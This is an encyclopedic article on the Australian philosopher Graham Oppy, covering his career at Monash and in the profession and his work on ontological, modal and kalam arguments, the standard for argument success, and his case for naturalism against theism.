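# Graham Oppy: career, philosophy of religion and the Turing Test entry

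## Education, posts and professional roles

Graham Oppy (born 1960) is an Australian philosopher who works mainly on the philosophy of religion, especially arguments for and against the existence of God. He received his doctorate from Princeton University in 1990 and has worked at Monash University in Melbourne since 1996. His books cover ontological arguments (arguments for God's existence from premises said to be knowable without observing the world), infinity, atheism and naturalism. He and the Monash computer scientist David Dowe wrote the Turing Test entry in the refereed online Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (SEP). Joaquin (2025) interviewed him when the journal *Religious Studies* began a series of interviews with distinguished philosophers of religion. *An interview with Graham Oppy* covers how he entered philosophy, his naturalism and his view that no argument for or against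 God succeeds.

Philosophers of religion ask whether there are any gods, what a god would have to be like, whether religious belief can be reasonable, and what to make of disagreement among thoughtful people on these questions. Unlike many theologians, they need not assume that any religion is true. Much of the work in English concerns the God of Judaism, Christianity and Islam, but the field can be wider. Oppy (2023), in *Some Thoughts about Comparative Philosophy of Religion*, points out that many religions have their own philosophical traditions, so anyone comparing the religions also has to compare their theories of knowledge, language, science and what exists.

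Theism is the view that there is a God, usually a single all-powerful, all-knowing and good creator. Atheism is the view that there is no God, and agnostics suspend judgement. Naturalism, as Oppy uses the term, is roughly the view that all causes are natural, so there are no gods or other supernatural agents. Every naturalist is therefore an atheist, but an atheist could still believe in ghosts. Oppy is both an atheist and a naturalist. The difference affects how one argues for atheism, as he explains in the abstract of his chapter *Arguments for Atheism* on PhilPeople's *Graham Oppy*. A direct argument attacks theism itself, for example as incoherent or improbable. An indirect argument supports another view that entails atheism, such as naturalism.

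### Melbourne and Princeton

Oppy settled on philosophy before he had studied any. In *A Conversation with Graham Oppy*, a May 2021 interview for an undergraduate philosophy journal, he told Bechaz, Cailes and Spiteri that he received Bertrand Russell's autobiography for his sixteenth birthday and decided that he wanted to be like Russell. Russell had studied mathematics and philosophy, so Oppy enrolled in two degrees to study both.

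The fullest record of these years is Oppy's own curriculum vitae, *Oppy Vitae*, which runs to about the year 2000. According to it, he was born in Benalla, Victoria, and entered Wesley College in Melbourne in 1973 on a full scholarship. He studied at the University of Melbourne from 1979 to 1985, completing a science degree with a major in mathematics and a minor in physics, and an honours arts degree with a major in philosophy. He won the university's Hastie Exhibition, a philosophy prize, at each of the four year levels.

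By his own estimate he took as many units in philosophy alone as a Monash arts student now takes for a whole degree, and then six full-year subjects in the honours year, with an examination on each. He puts this down partly to money: there were no student fees, and a student could live on a few hours of paid work. He also spent many hours in his teachers' offices. One of them, the logician Allen Hazen, told him which American departments were strong and who worked in them, and Oppy made up his mind to go to the best place that would take him. (The published interview places these mentors at Monash. That is almost certainly a slip for Melbourne, where he was studying.)

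Oppy went to Princeton on a Fulbright award in 1987, studied there until 1989 and received his doctorate in 1990. His supervisor was Gilbert Harman, who had taught at Princeton since 1963 and whom Princeton University (2021) remembered for his work on knowledge, the mind and morality. Oppy's most vivid memory of Princeton is of David Lewis, the metaphysician best known for holding that other possible worlds are as real as this one. Oppy tutored on one of Lewis's courses and sat in on the lectures. He thought they were brilliant, perhaps too brilliant, because the students came away asking why Lewis was telling them such obvious things.

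The dissertation, *Attitude Problems: Semantics for Propositional Attitude Ascriptions*, is about reports of what people believe, hope or want. Suppose Ann has often seen Hesperus, the evening star, and believes that it is bright. She has heard of Phosphorus, the morning star, but has never been up early enough to see it and thinks it is dim. Both names refer to Venus. "Ann believes that Hesperus is bright" seems true and "Ann believes that Phosphorus is bright" seems false, even though the sentences differ only in the name they use. In most sentences, swapping two names for the same thing cannot turn a truth into a falsehood. For example, if Hesperus has no moons, neither does Phosphorus.

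Philosophers give two main kinds of answer. Followers of Gottlob Frege hold that a name in a belief report stands for a way of thinking of the object, so the two reports credit Ann with different thoughts. They then have to explain why a name should function differently inside a belief report than outside it. Followers of Russell hold that a name contributes only the object it names, so the two reports are true or false together. They have to explain why the second report sounds wrong, perhaps by appealing to something misleading that a speaker would suggest by uttering it.

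Oppy published his own semantics for belief reports in 1992. Two years later he defended Nathan Salmon, a prominent Russellian, against an argument adapted from W. V. Quine. According to the argument, if names for the same thing are always interchangeable in belief reports, it follows in a few further steps that anyone who believes one truth believes every truth. Oppy argued that this does not refute Salmon's theory. He told Bechaz and colleagues that his doctoral work was very hard to explain to people outside the subject, whereas ethics, especially applied ethics, is fairly easy to communicate.

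Oppy does not see the next few years as a move from language to religion, and his publications support this. By 1991 he had published on Pascal's wager, ontological arguments and the claim that the universe must have had a first cause, as well as an article on the definition of art. Some of these early papers grew out of work for graduate classes, and others out of conversations with colleagues. With Frank Jackson and Peter Menzies he wrote on the two-envelope paradox, in which an apparently sound calculation favours swapping one sealed envelope of money for another, and then favours swapping back. With Jackson and Michael Smith he wrote on what makes a sentence capable of being true or false, and argued that this takes more than minimalists suppose. The book that influenced him most was J. L. Mackie's *The Miracle of Theism*, an atheist's examination of the arguments for God. He says that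 he still develops views and then discovers that Mackie had them first.

### Appointments and teaching

Oppy's first post was as a tutor at the University of Sydney in 1990. He was a lecturer at the University of Wollongong in 1991 and 1992, then held an Australian Research Council postdoctoral fellowship at the Australian National University from 1993 to 1995. His first book, on ontological arguments, resulted from that fellowship. He spent another half-year at the university as a research fellow before joining Monash as a senior lecturer in mid-1996. He became an associate professor in 2000 and a full professor in 2005. His curriculum vitae is more reliable than some online biographies, which have him at Wollongong from 1990, because he compiled it himself within about ten years of the events and it accounts for 1990 separately.

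He soon took on administration, and for most of the years from 2001 to 2012 he was running a school or helping to run the arts faculty. Monash University's profile of him gives these dates for his main offices, there and elsewhere:

| Office | Dates |
|---|---|
| Head, School of Philosophy, Linguistics and Bioethics, Monash | February to December 2001 |
| Head, School of Philosophy and Bioethics, Monash | 2002 to 2004, and 2009 |
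| Associate dean for research, Monash | August 2003 to February 2004, and July 2004 to December 2007 |
| Associate dean for graduate studies, Monash | 2007 |
| Chair of council, Australasian Association of Philosophy | July 2009 to July 2014 |
| Head, School of Philosophical, Historical and International Studies, Monash | 2010 to 2012 |
| Chief executive, Australasian Association of Philosophy | July 2014 to July 2019 |
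| Council member, Australian Academy of the Humanities | January 2017 to January 2020 |
| Steering committee, International Federation of Philosophical Societies | from July 2018 |

Online biographies still list several of these posts as current, including associate dean and chief executive of the association (AAP). The dated entries in the Monash profile are more reliable, and independent evidence supports them for the second post. Stuart Brock signed an AAP notice as chief executive in November 2019, and Tracy Bowell was chief executive at the time of the July 2026 AAP conference.

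Oppy has taught well beyond his research speciality. The two units he has taught longest, both since 1997, are a second-year course called God, Freedom and Evil and a third-year course in the philosophy of religion. The profile also lists logic, ethics, metaphysics, aesthetics, early modern philosophy, a first-year course called Science, Religion and Witchcraft, and honours seminars on truth, infinity and philosophical method. He taught philosophy of mind, the field to which the Turing Test belongs, in most years between 1996 and 2003. For some years he also took over when colleagues had to leave mid-semester, which is how he came to teach feminism and continental philosophy. He credits his broad undergraduate degree for making this possible.

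Oppy has also worked on school philosophy in Victoria, where the subject is offered in the last years of secondary school. He vetted material for the state's curriculum authority from 2009 and became one of its exam setters in November 2015.

### The profession

Oppy led the Australasian Association of Philosophy (AAP), the professional body for philosophers in Australia and New Zealand, for ten years, first as chair of its council and then as chief executive. He was also the founding editor of the *Australasian Philosophical Review*, which the AAP has published since 2017. The journal publishes articles together with other philosophers' responses to them, a format the AAP calls open peer commentary. The programme for the AAP's centenary conference, held in Melbourne in July 2023, lists Oppy as giving the Presidential Address (AAP 2023). This implies that he served as president, although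 his Monash profile does not mention that office.

The Australian Academy of the Humanities elected Oppy a fellow in 2009, as he records in a profile for The Conversation. He later sat on the academy's council and worked with Joy Damousi and others on a funded project about the future of the humanities in Australia. He also served three times between 2009 and 2015 on the Australian Research Council committee that assessed the quality of university research in the humanities and creative arts.

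His largest undertaking for the international federation was organising a World Congress of Philosophy in Melbourne that never took place. The federation holds the congress every five years, and in August 2018 its general assembly, meeting in Beijing, awarded the next one to Melbourne. The AAP (2018) announced that it would host the congress in July 2023, and Oppy became chief organiser. According to a press release on the World Congress of Philosophy (2020) blog, the event would bring together 2,250 delegates over seven days and be the first such congress in the Southern Hemisphere. The congress was instead held in Rome from 1 to 8 August 2024, as announced in Sapienza University of Rome's *Sapienza hosts the 25th World Congress of Philosophy*. In a welcome message on the World Congress of Philosophy site, the federation's president wrote that the choice of Rome dated from "the dark days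 of the Covid-19 pandemic". Oppy's Monash profile still describes the Melbourne congress as a coming event, so its other undated statements may also be out of date.

Oppy told Bechaz and colleagues that the academic job market for philosophers in Australia has been terrible since about 1975, because the new universities of the 1960s had filled their posts by then and hardly any departments have opened since. He tells students who want a career in the subject to expect to leave the country, or to use their training in government, teaching or university administration, as many of his own students have done. He also said that philosophy's leaders "just haven't resolved strongly enough to do something about" the small share of women in the field. He was one of those leaders himself, having led the national association from 2009 to 2019. He said that mathematicians at Monash had found lawful ways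 to appoint women specifically, and that philosophy departments could have done the same.

### The edited histories and other funded work

Oppy's most substantial work outside the philosophy of religion is a project on the history of philosophy in Australia and New Zealand. He ran it with Nick Trakakis, another philosopher of religion, and a large ARC grant paid for it. They began with a reference work, *A Companion to Philosophy in Australia and New Zealand* (2010). PhilPeople credits three further editors, Lynda Burns, Steve Gardner and Fiona Leigh, and Monash University Publishing's *Graham Oppy* also lists a second edition. Next came *The Antipodean Philosopher* (2011 and 2012), with one volume of public lectures and one of fourteen interviews. In a notice of the interviews included in Australian Book Review's *Graham Oppy*, the reviewer thought Peter Singer was the only one of the philosophers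 whom general readers would know. The project ended with a two-volume narrative history.

The same partnership produced a five-volume *History of Western Philosophy of Religion* and, under a later grant (2010–2016), a four-volume work of dialogue between philosophers of different religious traditions. One volume of the dialogues consists of exchanges among Christian philosophers who understand Christianity in very different ways. Oppy, an atheist known for his criticism of theistic arguments, has thus put considerable editorial work into presenting other people's religious views.

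Oppy also had grants for work in other areas. One, on Bayesian statistical inference, led to a paper with Dowe in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*. A project on teaching critical thinking led to a new undergraduate unit, and one on neglected problems about time, which ran from 2009 to 2013, may yet result in a book. PhilPeople lists 253 publications by Oppy, including book reviews and edited volumes.

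In May 2021 Oppy told his student interviewers that he would be "shuffling off fairly soon", but he does not seem to have retired. Monash University's *News and Events* reported a celebration of his 25 years of service in November 2022. In May 2025 he gave his department a paper, *Identity Theory*, defending a version of the view that experiences are states of the brain. The university's profile still calls him Professor of Philosophy. Its biographical text is old, but its list of finished projects includes one that closed on 19 December 2025, so at least part of the page is recent. No notice of his retirement has been found. This evidence suggests that he was still a professor at Monash in 2026, though the latest dated evidence of his work there is from 2025.

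The project that closed in December 2025 was called "A New Theory of Good Arguing". Oppy discussed it in the 2021 interview, when he had the grant but had not yet developed the theory. Asked for his most controversial opinion, he said it would probably be whatever he ended up saying about what makes arguing good. In November 2024 he gave a talk titled "Arguing" at PhilEvents' *Monash Philosophy Departmental Workshop*.

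## Why Oppy thinks arguments about God do not succeed

Oppy was studying what makes an argument good long before he received a grant to do so. In *Ontological Arguments and Belief in God* (1996) and *Arguing about Gods* (2006), he goes through the known arguments for and against God, looking in each for a premise that a reasonable opponent could reject. *Philosophical Perspectives on Infinity* (2006) supplies some of the mathematics and metaphysics he needs. He concludes that no argument on either side ought to change the minds of reasonable people who disagree with it.

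### Ontological arguments

Anselm of Canterbury gave the first ontological argument in 1078. He reasoned that if a being than which no greater can be conceived existed only in the mind, we could conceive of a greater being, one that also exists in reality. Since that is absurd, he concluded that the being exists in reality. Oppy's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Ontological Arguments*, first published in 1996, distinguishes six kinds of ontological argument. The scheme is modified from the one in his book, and its details have changed over time (the 2007 version of the entry listed seven kinds). The table gives a simplified example of each kind and the main objection to it.

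| Kind | Example | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | By definition, God has every perfection. Existence is a perfection. So God exists. | It follows only that God exists according to the definition. |
| Conceptual | I can conceive of a being than which no greater can be conceived. If it did not exist, I could conceive of a greater one. So it exists. | The same reasoning would show that a perfect island exists. |
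| Modal | Possibly, God exists. If God exists, God exists necessarily. So God exists. | A parallel argument leads to the opposite conclusion. |
| Meinongian | "The existent perfect being is existent" is true, like every sentence of that form. So a perfect being exists. | "The existent Martian is existent" has the same form. |
| Higher-order | Necessary existence and the other divine attributes are "positive" properties. Whatever a positive property entails is positive. So something has them all. | Atheists can deny that these properties are positive. |
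| Hegelian | Hegel endorsed an ontological argument but never set out its premises. | There is no clear argument to assess. |

Meinongian arguments are named after Alexius Meinong, who held that there are truths about things that do not exist, such as that Santa Claus has a white beard. The best-known higher-order argument is by the logician Kurt Gödel. One of his rules, which the table leaves out, is that a property and its negation cannot both be positive. An impossible property entails every property and its negation, so it cannot be positive. An atheist who thinks that nothing could be necessarily omnipotent will therefore deny that necessary omnipotence is positive.

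In the 1996 book Oppy also claimed to have an objection that would defeat every ontological argument, including ones nobody had thought of yet. He restates it in *Reply to Langtry*. An atheist will reject the premise of "God is the creator of the universe, therefore God exists" because it already assumes that there is a God. The theist could instead say "According to my definition, God is the creator of the universe". The atheist can accept that, but then the conclusion does not follow. Oppy thought every ontological argument faced this dilemma. Either its premises commit the speaker to God's existence, so it begs the question, or a phrase such as "according to my definition" removes that commitment, so it is invalid.

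Bruce Langtry objected in 1999 that a theist can use conditional premises, such as "If God exists, nothing could prevent God's existence", which atheists can accept without adding "according to" anything. Oppy replied that such a conditional cannot help. If the other premises do not entail that God exists, they could all be true in a situation where there is no God. The conditional would also be true in that situation, at least on the standard logical reading, because its first part would be false. All the premises would then be true and the conclusion false, so adding the conditional does not make the argument valid.

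Oppy thought Langtry's criticism failed, but he gave up the general objection in the same paper. The example that persuaded him was "According to a certain story, God exists. Everything in the story is true. Therefore God exists". This is a bad argument, but it is valid, and neither premise refers to God in the way the objection requires. He kept the more modest claim that every ontological argument so far is invalid, begs the question, or proves the existence of something with no religious significance, such as the physical universe. He supports this claim by examining the arguments one by one, so it does not rule out a better argument in future.

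The general objection resembles Oppy's doctoral work on belief reports. "According to the story" functions much like "Ann believes that", because one can accept the whole sentence without accepting the part after the phrase. However, Oppy calls the objection something of an afterthought, an attempt to generalise a pattern he had noticed in particular cases, and he credits David Lewis with the underlying strategy. In 1970 Lewis argued that Anselm's argument has two readings that are easy to confuse, one invalid and the other question-begging. Oppy's training in the philosophy of language probably helped him extend the idea, but there is no evidence that he took it from his dissertation. By 2018, in his *Introduction* to a collection on ontological arguments, Oppy doubted that any plausible theory of how words refer could defeat the best-known versions.

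### The modal argument

The modal argument shows most clearly why Oppy thinks a valid argument can be useless in a dispute. It concerns what is possible and what is necessary. Philosophers often explain these notions in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. Something is possible if it is true in at least one possible world, and necessary if it is true in all of them. The argument runs:

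1. Possibly, God exists.
2. Necessarily, if God exists, then God exists necessarily.
3. So, possibly, God exists necessarily.
4. So God exists necessarily.
5. So God exists.

The first premise means that God exists in some possible world. The second means that God's existence is necessary in that world, which gives step 3. Step 4 depends on a system of logic called S5, in which what is possible or necessary does not vary from one world to another, so if God's existence is necessary in any world, it is necessary in ours. In symbols, ◇□G entails □G, where G means "God exists", ◇ means "possibly" and □ means "necessarily". The last step follows because whatever is true in every world is true in ours.

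With the same second premise and logic, the argument can instead start from "Possibly, God does not exist", which means that there is a world without God. If there were also a world with God, then by the reasoning just given, God would exist in every world, including the one without God, which is a contradiction. So God exists in no world, including ours.

Both arguments are valid. If the shared premise is true, God exists either in every world or in none, so exactly one of the two opening premises is true. Theists will say the first is true, atheists will say the second is, and agnostics will not know. As Oppy points out, we already knew that these groups disagree about whether God exists, so the arguments have not advanced anyone's knowledge.

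An agnostic can say that God may exist, for all anyone knows, without granting the first premise. "Possible" often means only "true for all I know", which is why it can seem stubborn to deny that God's existence is possible. The argument needs a different sense of the word. Someone who has not checked a fifty-digit number may say that it is possibly prime and possibly not prime. But whether a number is prime could not have been otherwise, so in the sense the argument needs, only one of these is possible.

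Alvin Plantinga, who gave the most influential version in 1974, claimed that the argument shows it is rational to accept its conclusion, since it is rational to accept the possibility premise. He did not claim that it proves God's existence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry argues that anyone who thinks belief in God irrational will think the same of that premise, and that the argument does nothing to defend it. Theists need an independent reason to prefer "possibly God exists" to "possibly God does not exist", and much of the recent debate is about whether there is one. A survey article, *Modal Ontological Arguments*, describes attempts to draw on modern theories of how we know what is possible, but reports that modal arguments have won few converts.

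### The kalam argument and infinity

Cosmological arguments start from some general fact about the world, such as that things have causes. In the kalam version, whatever begins to exist has a cause; the universe began to exist; so the universe has a cause. Its defenders then argue that the cause is God. Medieval Islamic theologians developed the argument, and the American philosopher William Lane Craig revived it in 1979. Craig supports the second premise with evidence from Big Bang cosmology and with philosophical arguments that the past cannot be infinite.

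Oppy's first paper on the subject, in 1991, defended J. L. Mackie against Craig, who had called Mackie's criticisms superficial. One of Mackie and Craig's disagreements was whether an infinite past could have reached the present. Craig holds that nobody can get through an infinite series by taking its members one at a time. Mackie replied that this argument tacitly assumes a first day infinitely long ago. If the past is infinite, there was no first day, and every past day is a finite number of days away from today. Craig thinks this misses the problem, which is how the whole series could have elapsed.

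The exchange continued until 1995, when, according to his curriculum vitae, Oppy published three more papers on kalam arguments. One was a direct reply to Craig, and another dealt with Craig's criticisms of Paul Davies, Stephen Hawking and Adolf Grünbaum. The third was about subtraction and similar operations on infinite numbers. If we remove all the even numbers from the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, infinitely many are left. If we remove every number above three, only three are left. In both cases we removed as many numbers as we started with, so "infinity minus infinity" seems to have two answers. Craig concludes that an infinite collection of real things is impossible. A critic can reply that mathematicians do not define subtraction for infinite numbers in this way. In each case it is clear which numbers remain, and there is no contradiction.

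*Philosophical Perspectives on Infinity* treats such puzzles at length. The book is a scaled-down version of a larger project called "God and Infinity" (Shulman, 2006). It covers counting, space and time, probability and decision, and "super-tasks" (Craig, 2008), in which someone performs infinitely many operations in a finite time. Oppy thinks the supposed absurdities of infinite collections are just what we should expect if such collections existed. Infinite collections behave differently from finite ones, but that alone does not make them impossible. If he is right, Craig loses one of the main philosophical reasons for thinking that the universe had a beginning, though not the evidence from cosmology.

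Even if the universe did begin, the argument still depends on its first premise, that everything that comes into existence has a cause. In *Arguing about Gods*, Oppy declines to accept this premise until he knows more about what causation is, and he lists eight groups of questions about it. Craig (2008), in *Arguing Successfully about God*, considers the premise obviously true and regards many objections of this kind as quibbles. Oppy has not shown that the premise is false, but he needs only to show that a reasonable person could doubt it.

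In the book on infinity, Oppy also argues against the principle of sufficient reason, according to which every truth has an explanation. Many other cosmological arguments depend on some version of this principle. Pruss (2007), in a review of *Arguing about Gods*, identifies Oppy's case as essentially a well-known argument by Peter van Inwagen. The argument concerns the single enormous truth formed by joining all the contingent truths, meaning those that could have been false. If a necessary truth explained this enormous truth, it would be necessary too, which it is not. If a contingent truth explained it, that truth would be part of what it explains, and so would have to explain itself. So the enormous truth has no explanation, and the principle is false. The first step, about a necessary truth, assumes that an explanation guarantees what it explains, which a defender of the principle could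 deny. Pruss complains that neither of Oppy's 2006 books discusses the published criticisms of van Inwagen's argument.

### The standard of success

Philosophers call an argument sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Oppy thinks soundness is far from enough for an argument to succeed. For example, every theist who accepts ordinary logic must think this argument sound: "Either 2 + 2 = 5 or God exists; 2 + 2 is not 5; therefore God exists". An atheist can build an argument for atheism that looks just as sound, but neither argument would persuade anyone.

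*Arguing about Gods* holds that, where people have long disagreed about a claim, an argument for it is successful only if it ought to persuade all reasonable people who do not yet accept the claim. A successful argument may still fail to persuade some people because they are being unreasonable, and an argument that persuades people through a confusion is not successful. Craig quotes Oppy as concluding that, by this standard, there are "no arguments that ought to persuade those who have reasonable views" about God to change their minds.

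Oppy thinks arguments against God do not succeed either. He holds that theists can reasonably reject the argument from evil, which infers from the suffering and wrongdoing in the world that there is no all-powerful and perfectly good God. Reasonable people begin with different beliefs and encounter different evidence, so he thinks they can reasonably end up as theists, atheists or agnostics. A theist may even reasonably think that some argument for God is sound. Oppy argues for his own atheism by comparing whole worldviews instead.

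Reviewers admired the book's range but not its standard. Pruss called it the most comprehensive critical examination of arguments for God then available. He praised its treatment of design arguments but found its discussion of Thomas Aquinas substandard, because Oppy faults Aquinas for not proving in one place what he argues for elsewhere. Craig called the book essential reading for anyone interested in arguments for God.

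Craig's main complaint is that Oppy's standard for a successful argument is unrealistically high. Few defenders of theistic arguments think their premises are so compelling that only an irrational person could deny them. If an argument leads one reasonable atheist to believe in God from premises that person already accepted, Craig sees no reason to call it a failure merely because other reasonable people reject a premise. In his view, success comes in degrees and can vary from person to person. He adds that Oppy's standard is self-defeating, because philosophers have long disagreed about what makes an argument successful and Oppy has no argument for his own standard that ought to persuade everyone.

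The charge that Oppy's view about success is self-defeating is weaker than it looks, because he thinks people can reasonably hold views for which they have no successful argument. He can hold his own view about success on those terms, but he cannot then expect Craig to adopt it.

Oppy concedes that his account "sets the bar very high". His 2018 *Introduction* in effect defends it by considering a theist and an atheist who have worked out exactly where they agree and disagree. If the theist uses a premise that the atheist rejects, the argument gives the atheist no reason to accept its conclusion. If the theist uses only premises that the atheist accepts, and these entail that God exists, the atheist's beliefs are inconsistent. The atheist then has to change some belief, but might give up one of the premises and remain an atheist. Oppy concludes that a deductive argument can only expose an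 inconsistency in such a dispute. Arguments have other uses, such as helping people discover what their beliefs commit them to.

This explains why an argument fails with someone who rejects a premise, but not why an argument has to work on everyone. It fits fairly well with Craig's suggestion that success can vary from person to person. The modal argument does badly even by a lower standard, because it offers an undecided person no reason to accept its first premise. But someone could find both premises of the kalam argument plausible without already believing in God, so whether it counts as a failure depends much more on how high a standard Oppy sets.

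Pruss raises a separate problem about combining arguments. Oppy tries to show that, for each argument, some reasonable person could reject a premise. It does not follow that any one reasonable person could reject a premise in all of them, since the grounds for one rejection may conflict with the grounds for another. A person could also doubt every argument and still think that God probably exists. If someone gives each of twelve independent doctrines a 10 per cent chance of being true, and any one of them would establish God's existence, the chance that at least one is true is about 72 per cent. Oppy responds that we should look at the total evidence instead of adding up arguments. That seems right, since there may be many arguments against God's existence as well, but it means that finding a doubtful premise in each argument cannot settle how probable God's existence is.

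Oppy's 2018 *Introduction* ends by saying that philosophers do not fully understand the standards for successful arguments, but might within the next fifty years. His project on good arguing began in November 2021 and has ended, but Monash University does not link any publications to it. The recent articles on his Monash profile are about other subjects, such as Pascal's wager and Kant. No published statement of the new theory has been found, so it is unclear whether Oppy has changed the standard that Craig criticised.

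## Oppy's case for naturalism and the replies to it

Oppy does not think that atheism wins by default, even if every argument for God is unconvincing. We can deny that a china teapot is orbiting Pluto without looking for it, but in *Arguments for Atheism* he rejects any general presumption against claims that something exists. He also does not think the burden of proof matters much in this dispute. An atheist therefore needs a positive case, and he thinks the most promising approach is to compare theism with a rival theory, naturalism, and judge which is better overall.

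Oppy told Styles in *The best books on Atheist Philosophy of Religion* (2018) that his undergraduate course in the philosophy of religion had two textbooks, Richard Swinburne's *The Existence of God* and Mackie's *The Miracle of Theism*. Swinburne argues that many pieces of evidence together make God's existence probable. Mackie, who also discusses theories of why people are religious, weighs the evidence and concludes that there is probably no God. Oppy's own case resembles Swinburne's in form but reaches a conclusion like Mackie's. Mackie's book impressed him far more than Russell's *Why I Am Not a Christian*, which he had admired as a teenager. He still thinks that, for its size, it covers the arguments better than any other book, though stronger versions of many of them have appeared since.

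### Comparing the theories

In *The Best Argument against God* (2013), Oppy starts with deliberately minimal versions of theism and naturalism. According to minimal theism, God is the source or original cause of everything that can have one, including the natural world. Minimal naturalism is just the claim that all causes are natural. He later turns to standard theism, which adds that God is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good.

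He judges the theories by their simplicity, their fit with the data, how much they explain, and how well they predict new data and guide research. These criteria give no verdict if one theory fits the data better but leaves more unexplained. The book has no formula for such trade-offs, although Oppy and Dowe had defended one for statistical theories in "Bayes not Bust!" (2007). It does not need one if naturalism is better than theism in one respect and no worse in any other. That is what Oppy tries to show. The argument runs roughly as follows:

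1. Naturalism is simpler than theism.
2. Theism does not explain any data better than naturalism does.
3. If one theory is simpler than another and explains all the data at least as well, we should prefer it.
4. So we should prefer naturalism to theism.
5. If naturalism is true, there is no God.
6. So we have good reason to prefer atheism to theism.

Oppy (2017), in *An Argument for Atheism from Naturalism*, gives a similar outline and warns that it is only an outline. Most of the full argument is support for step 2, given separately for each kind of data.

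To see the case for step 1, suppose a theist and a naturalist agree about every natural thing, power and law. The theist then believes in everything the naturalist believes in, and also in God and in causal relations between God and nature. Theists therefore need to explain something better than naturalists do to justify the addition, though this alone does not show that theism is false. Further doctrines can add to the theist's disadvantage. In an interview for the podcast Trinities, Oppy counted the doctrine of the Trinity as a disadvantage of Christian theism.

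### Scoring the data

In *Minimal Theism and Naturalism*, the book's central chapter, Oppy considers nine kinds of data, including the structure of causes, the history of the earth, morality, consciousness and religious experience, and concludes that none of them favours theism. In the next chapter, he compares naturalism with standard theism on suffering, salvation, the meaning of life, God's hiddenness and the existence of unbelievers.

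Theists often say that God explains why there are any causes and effects at all. In *Arguments for Atheism*, Oppy replies by listing the possible structures of the whole causal order and the answer each allows.

| Shape of the causal order | Why is there a causal order? |
|---|---|
| Every cause has an earlier cause, without end | There has always been one. |
| There was a first state, and it had to exist | There had to be this first state. |
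| The first state could have been different, but some things in it had to exist | There had to be some first state or other. |
| Nothing in the first state had to exist | There is no further reason. |

A theist includes God in the causal order and a naturalist does not, but both can give any of these answers. Oppy therefore concludes that neither view has the better explanation, and that naturalism is preferable because it is simpler.

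Oppy himself prefers a first state that had to exist. He combines this with a theory of possibility on which every possible world starts as the actual world did and diverges from it only by chance. If there were no gods at the start, and nothing natural could turn into a god, then gods are impossible. He recommends that theists adopt the parallel view that God was there from the start, so naturalism is impossible. The modal ontological argument requires settling whether God is possible, but on this theory of possibility nobody can do that without first settling whether God exists.

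Oppy treats fine-tuning in the same way. Many physicists think that life could not have arisen if certain physical constants had been slightly different. If the life-permitting values were fixed from the start, the four answers in the table are again open to both sides. If they were not, only chance could have fixed them later. A theist can object that, even if both sides have an answer, a God who wanted living creatures would make life-permitting values likely, whereas nothing in naturalism seems to. Oppy could reply that the theist must then explain why God wanted living creatures, which raises the same four options. But this does not fully meet the objection, because evidence can favour a theory that contains something unexplained.

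Suffering is different because its weight as evidence depends on the version of theism. Minimal theism allows that the source of the natural world might not care about anyone, so suffering does not count against it. Suffering is more surprising if the source is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good. *Arguments for Atheism* cites William Rowe's argument that such a God would probably not permit certain horrendous evils, and Paul Draper's argument from the way pain and pleasure are distributed among animals and people. A naturalist has no reason to expect that distribution to be fair or kind. Theists can say that God has good reasons for allowing suffering, perhaps ones we cannot understand, but this adds a claim to their theory.

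Oppy points out that even if these arguments succeed, they refute only one kind of theism. But Step 2 of his comparison requires only the much weaker claim that theism does not explain suffering better than naturalism does, and few theists would say that it does.

His treatment of religious experience also relies on simplicity. People have reported meeting many kinds of gods, angels, ghosts, ancestor spirits and fairies. Theists usually have to accept some of these reports and explain away the rest, while a naturalist can explain them all in the same way. He thinks consciousness gives theism no advantage either. A theist who connects experiences with God or souls, and not just the brain, still has to say what the connection is, and has the same options as the naturalist. In the 2013 book he adds that even if immaterial souls existed, a naturalist could suppose that sufficiently developed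 brains produce them. That seems doubtful, since it is hard to see why a soul that acted on the brain would count as part of nature.

### A best argument that does not succeed

Oppy uses the book's title to mean only that this argument is better than the others, so it doesn't contradict his view that no argument about God succeeds. In the book, an argument succeeds against an opponent if its premises support its conclusion and the opponent believes all of them. This standard is easier to meet than the one Craig criticised, because the argument has to work only on that opponent. Oppy's argument still fails with most theists, who think that God explains at least some of the data better.

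Oppy is more pessimistic in *Arguments for Atheism*. He says that his comparison treats the kinds of data it covers too briefly, leaves out others and needs a better account of what makes one theory preferable to another. He can imagine someone filling these gaps, but he doubts that anyone could finish the task, even in principle. His view of arguments about God had not changed by 2025, when Joaquin interviewed him.

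Oppy is nevertheless a confident atheist. Premier Unbelievable, a Christian media outlet, quotes a 2013 paper in which he wrote that the probability of theism "is so low that it approximates to zero". This is consistent with his view that well-informed people can reasonably be theists, but he needs to explain how people who know the same evidence can reasonably think theism true if that evidence makes it almost certainly false. His best answer is probably that they weigh the evidence differently, and that no neutral method exists for deciding who has weighed it correctly.

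### The later books

Oppy presented his 1996 book on ontological arguments as part of a defence of agnosticism, but later came to see it as a defence of atheism. His recent books are openly about atheism and naturalism. In *Naturalism and Religion* (2018), he mostly defends naturalism, arguing that the best naturalist worldviews can withstand criticism from defenders of the best religious ones. His *Atheism and Agnosticism* (2018) is an elementary introduction that distinguishes the two positions from others that people confuse with them.

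*Is There a God?* (2021), a debate with the theist philosopher Kenneth Pearce, contains a fuller statement of his naturalism. Schmid (2022), in *Naturalism, classical theism, and first causes*, picks out three main claims from it, besides the theory that possible histories share a beginning and diverge only by chance:

- All causes are natural, meaning that a complete and true science would recognise them.
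- The only things with minds are organisms that evolved fairly recently and things those organisms have made.
- Nothing that causes anything is divine or worthy of worship.

The 2013 book needed something like this. Oppy's method requires him to describe the two theories in equal detail, but in the book he gave standard theism several specific claims about God and left naturalism almost as general as before. Naturalism was therefore easier to defend, because it made fewer definite claims.

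### Craig on the necessary first state

In Reasonable Faith's *Matt Fradd Interviews Dr. Craig, Pt 1* (January 2020), Craig said that Oppy was without doubt the most formidable atheist alive and called him "scary smart". Interviewers have asked Oppy about the remark ever since. In a December 2024 video interview, Oppy said, "I wish Bill hadn't said what he said."

In Reasonable Faith's *Questions on Graham Oppy, The Atonement, and Debate Technique* (2021), however, Craig calls Oppy's idea of a necessary first state bizarre and says there is no evidence for it. According to Craig, most cosmologists think the universe's initial conditions and laws could have been different.

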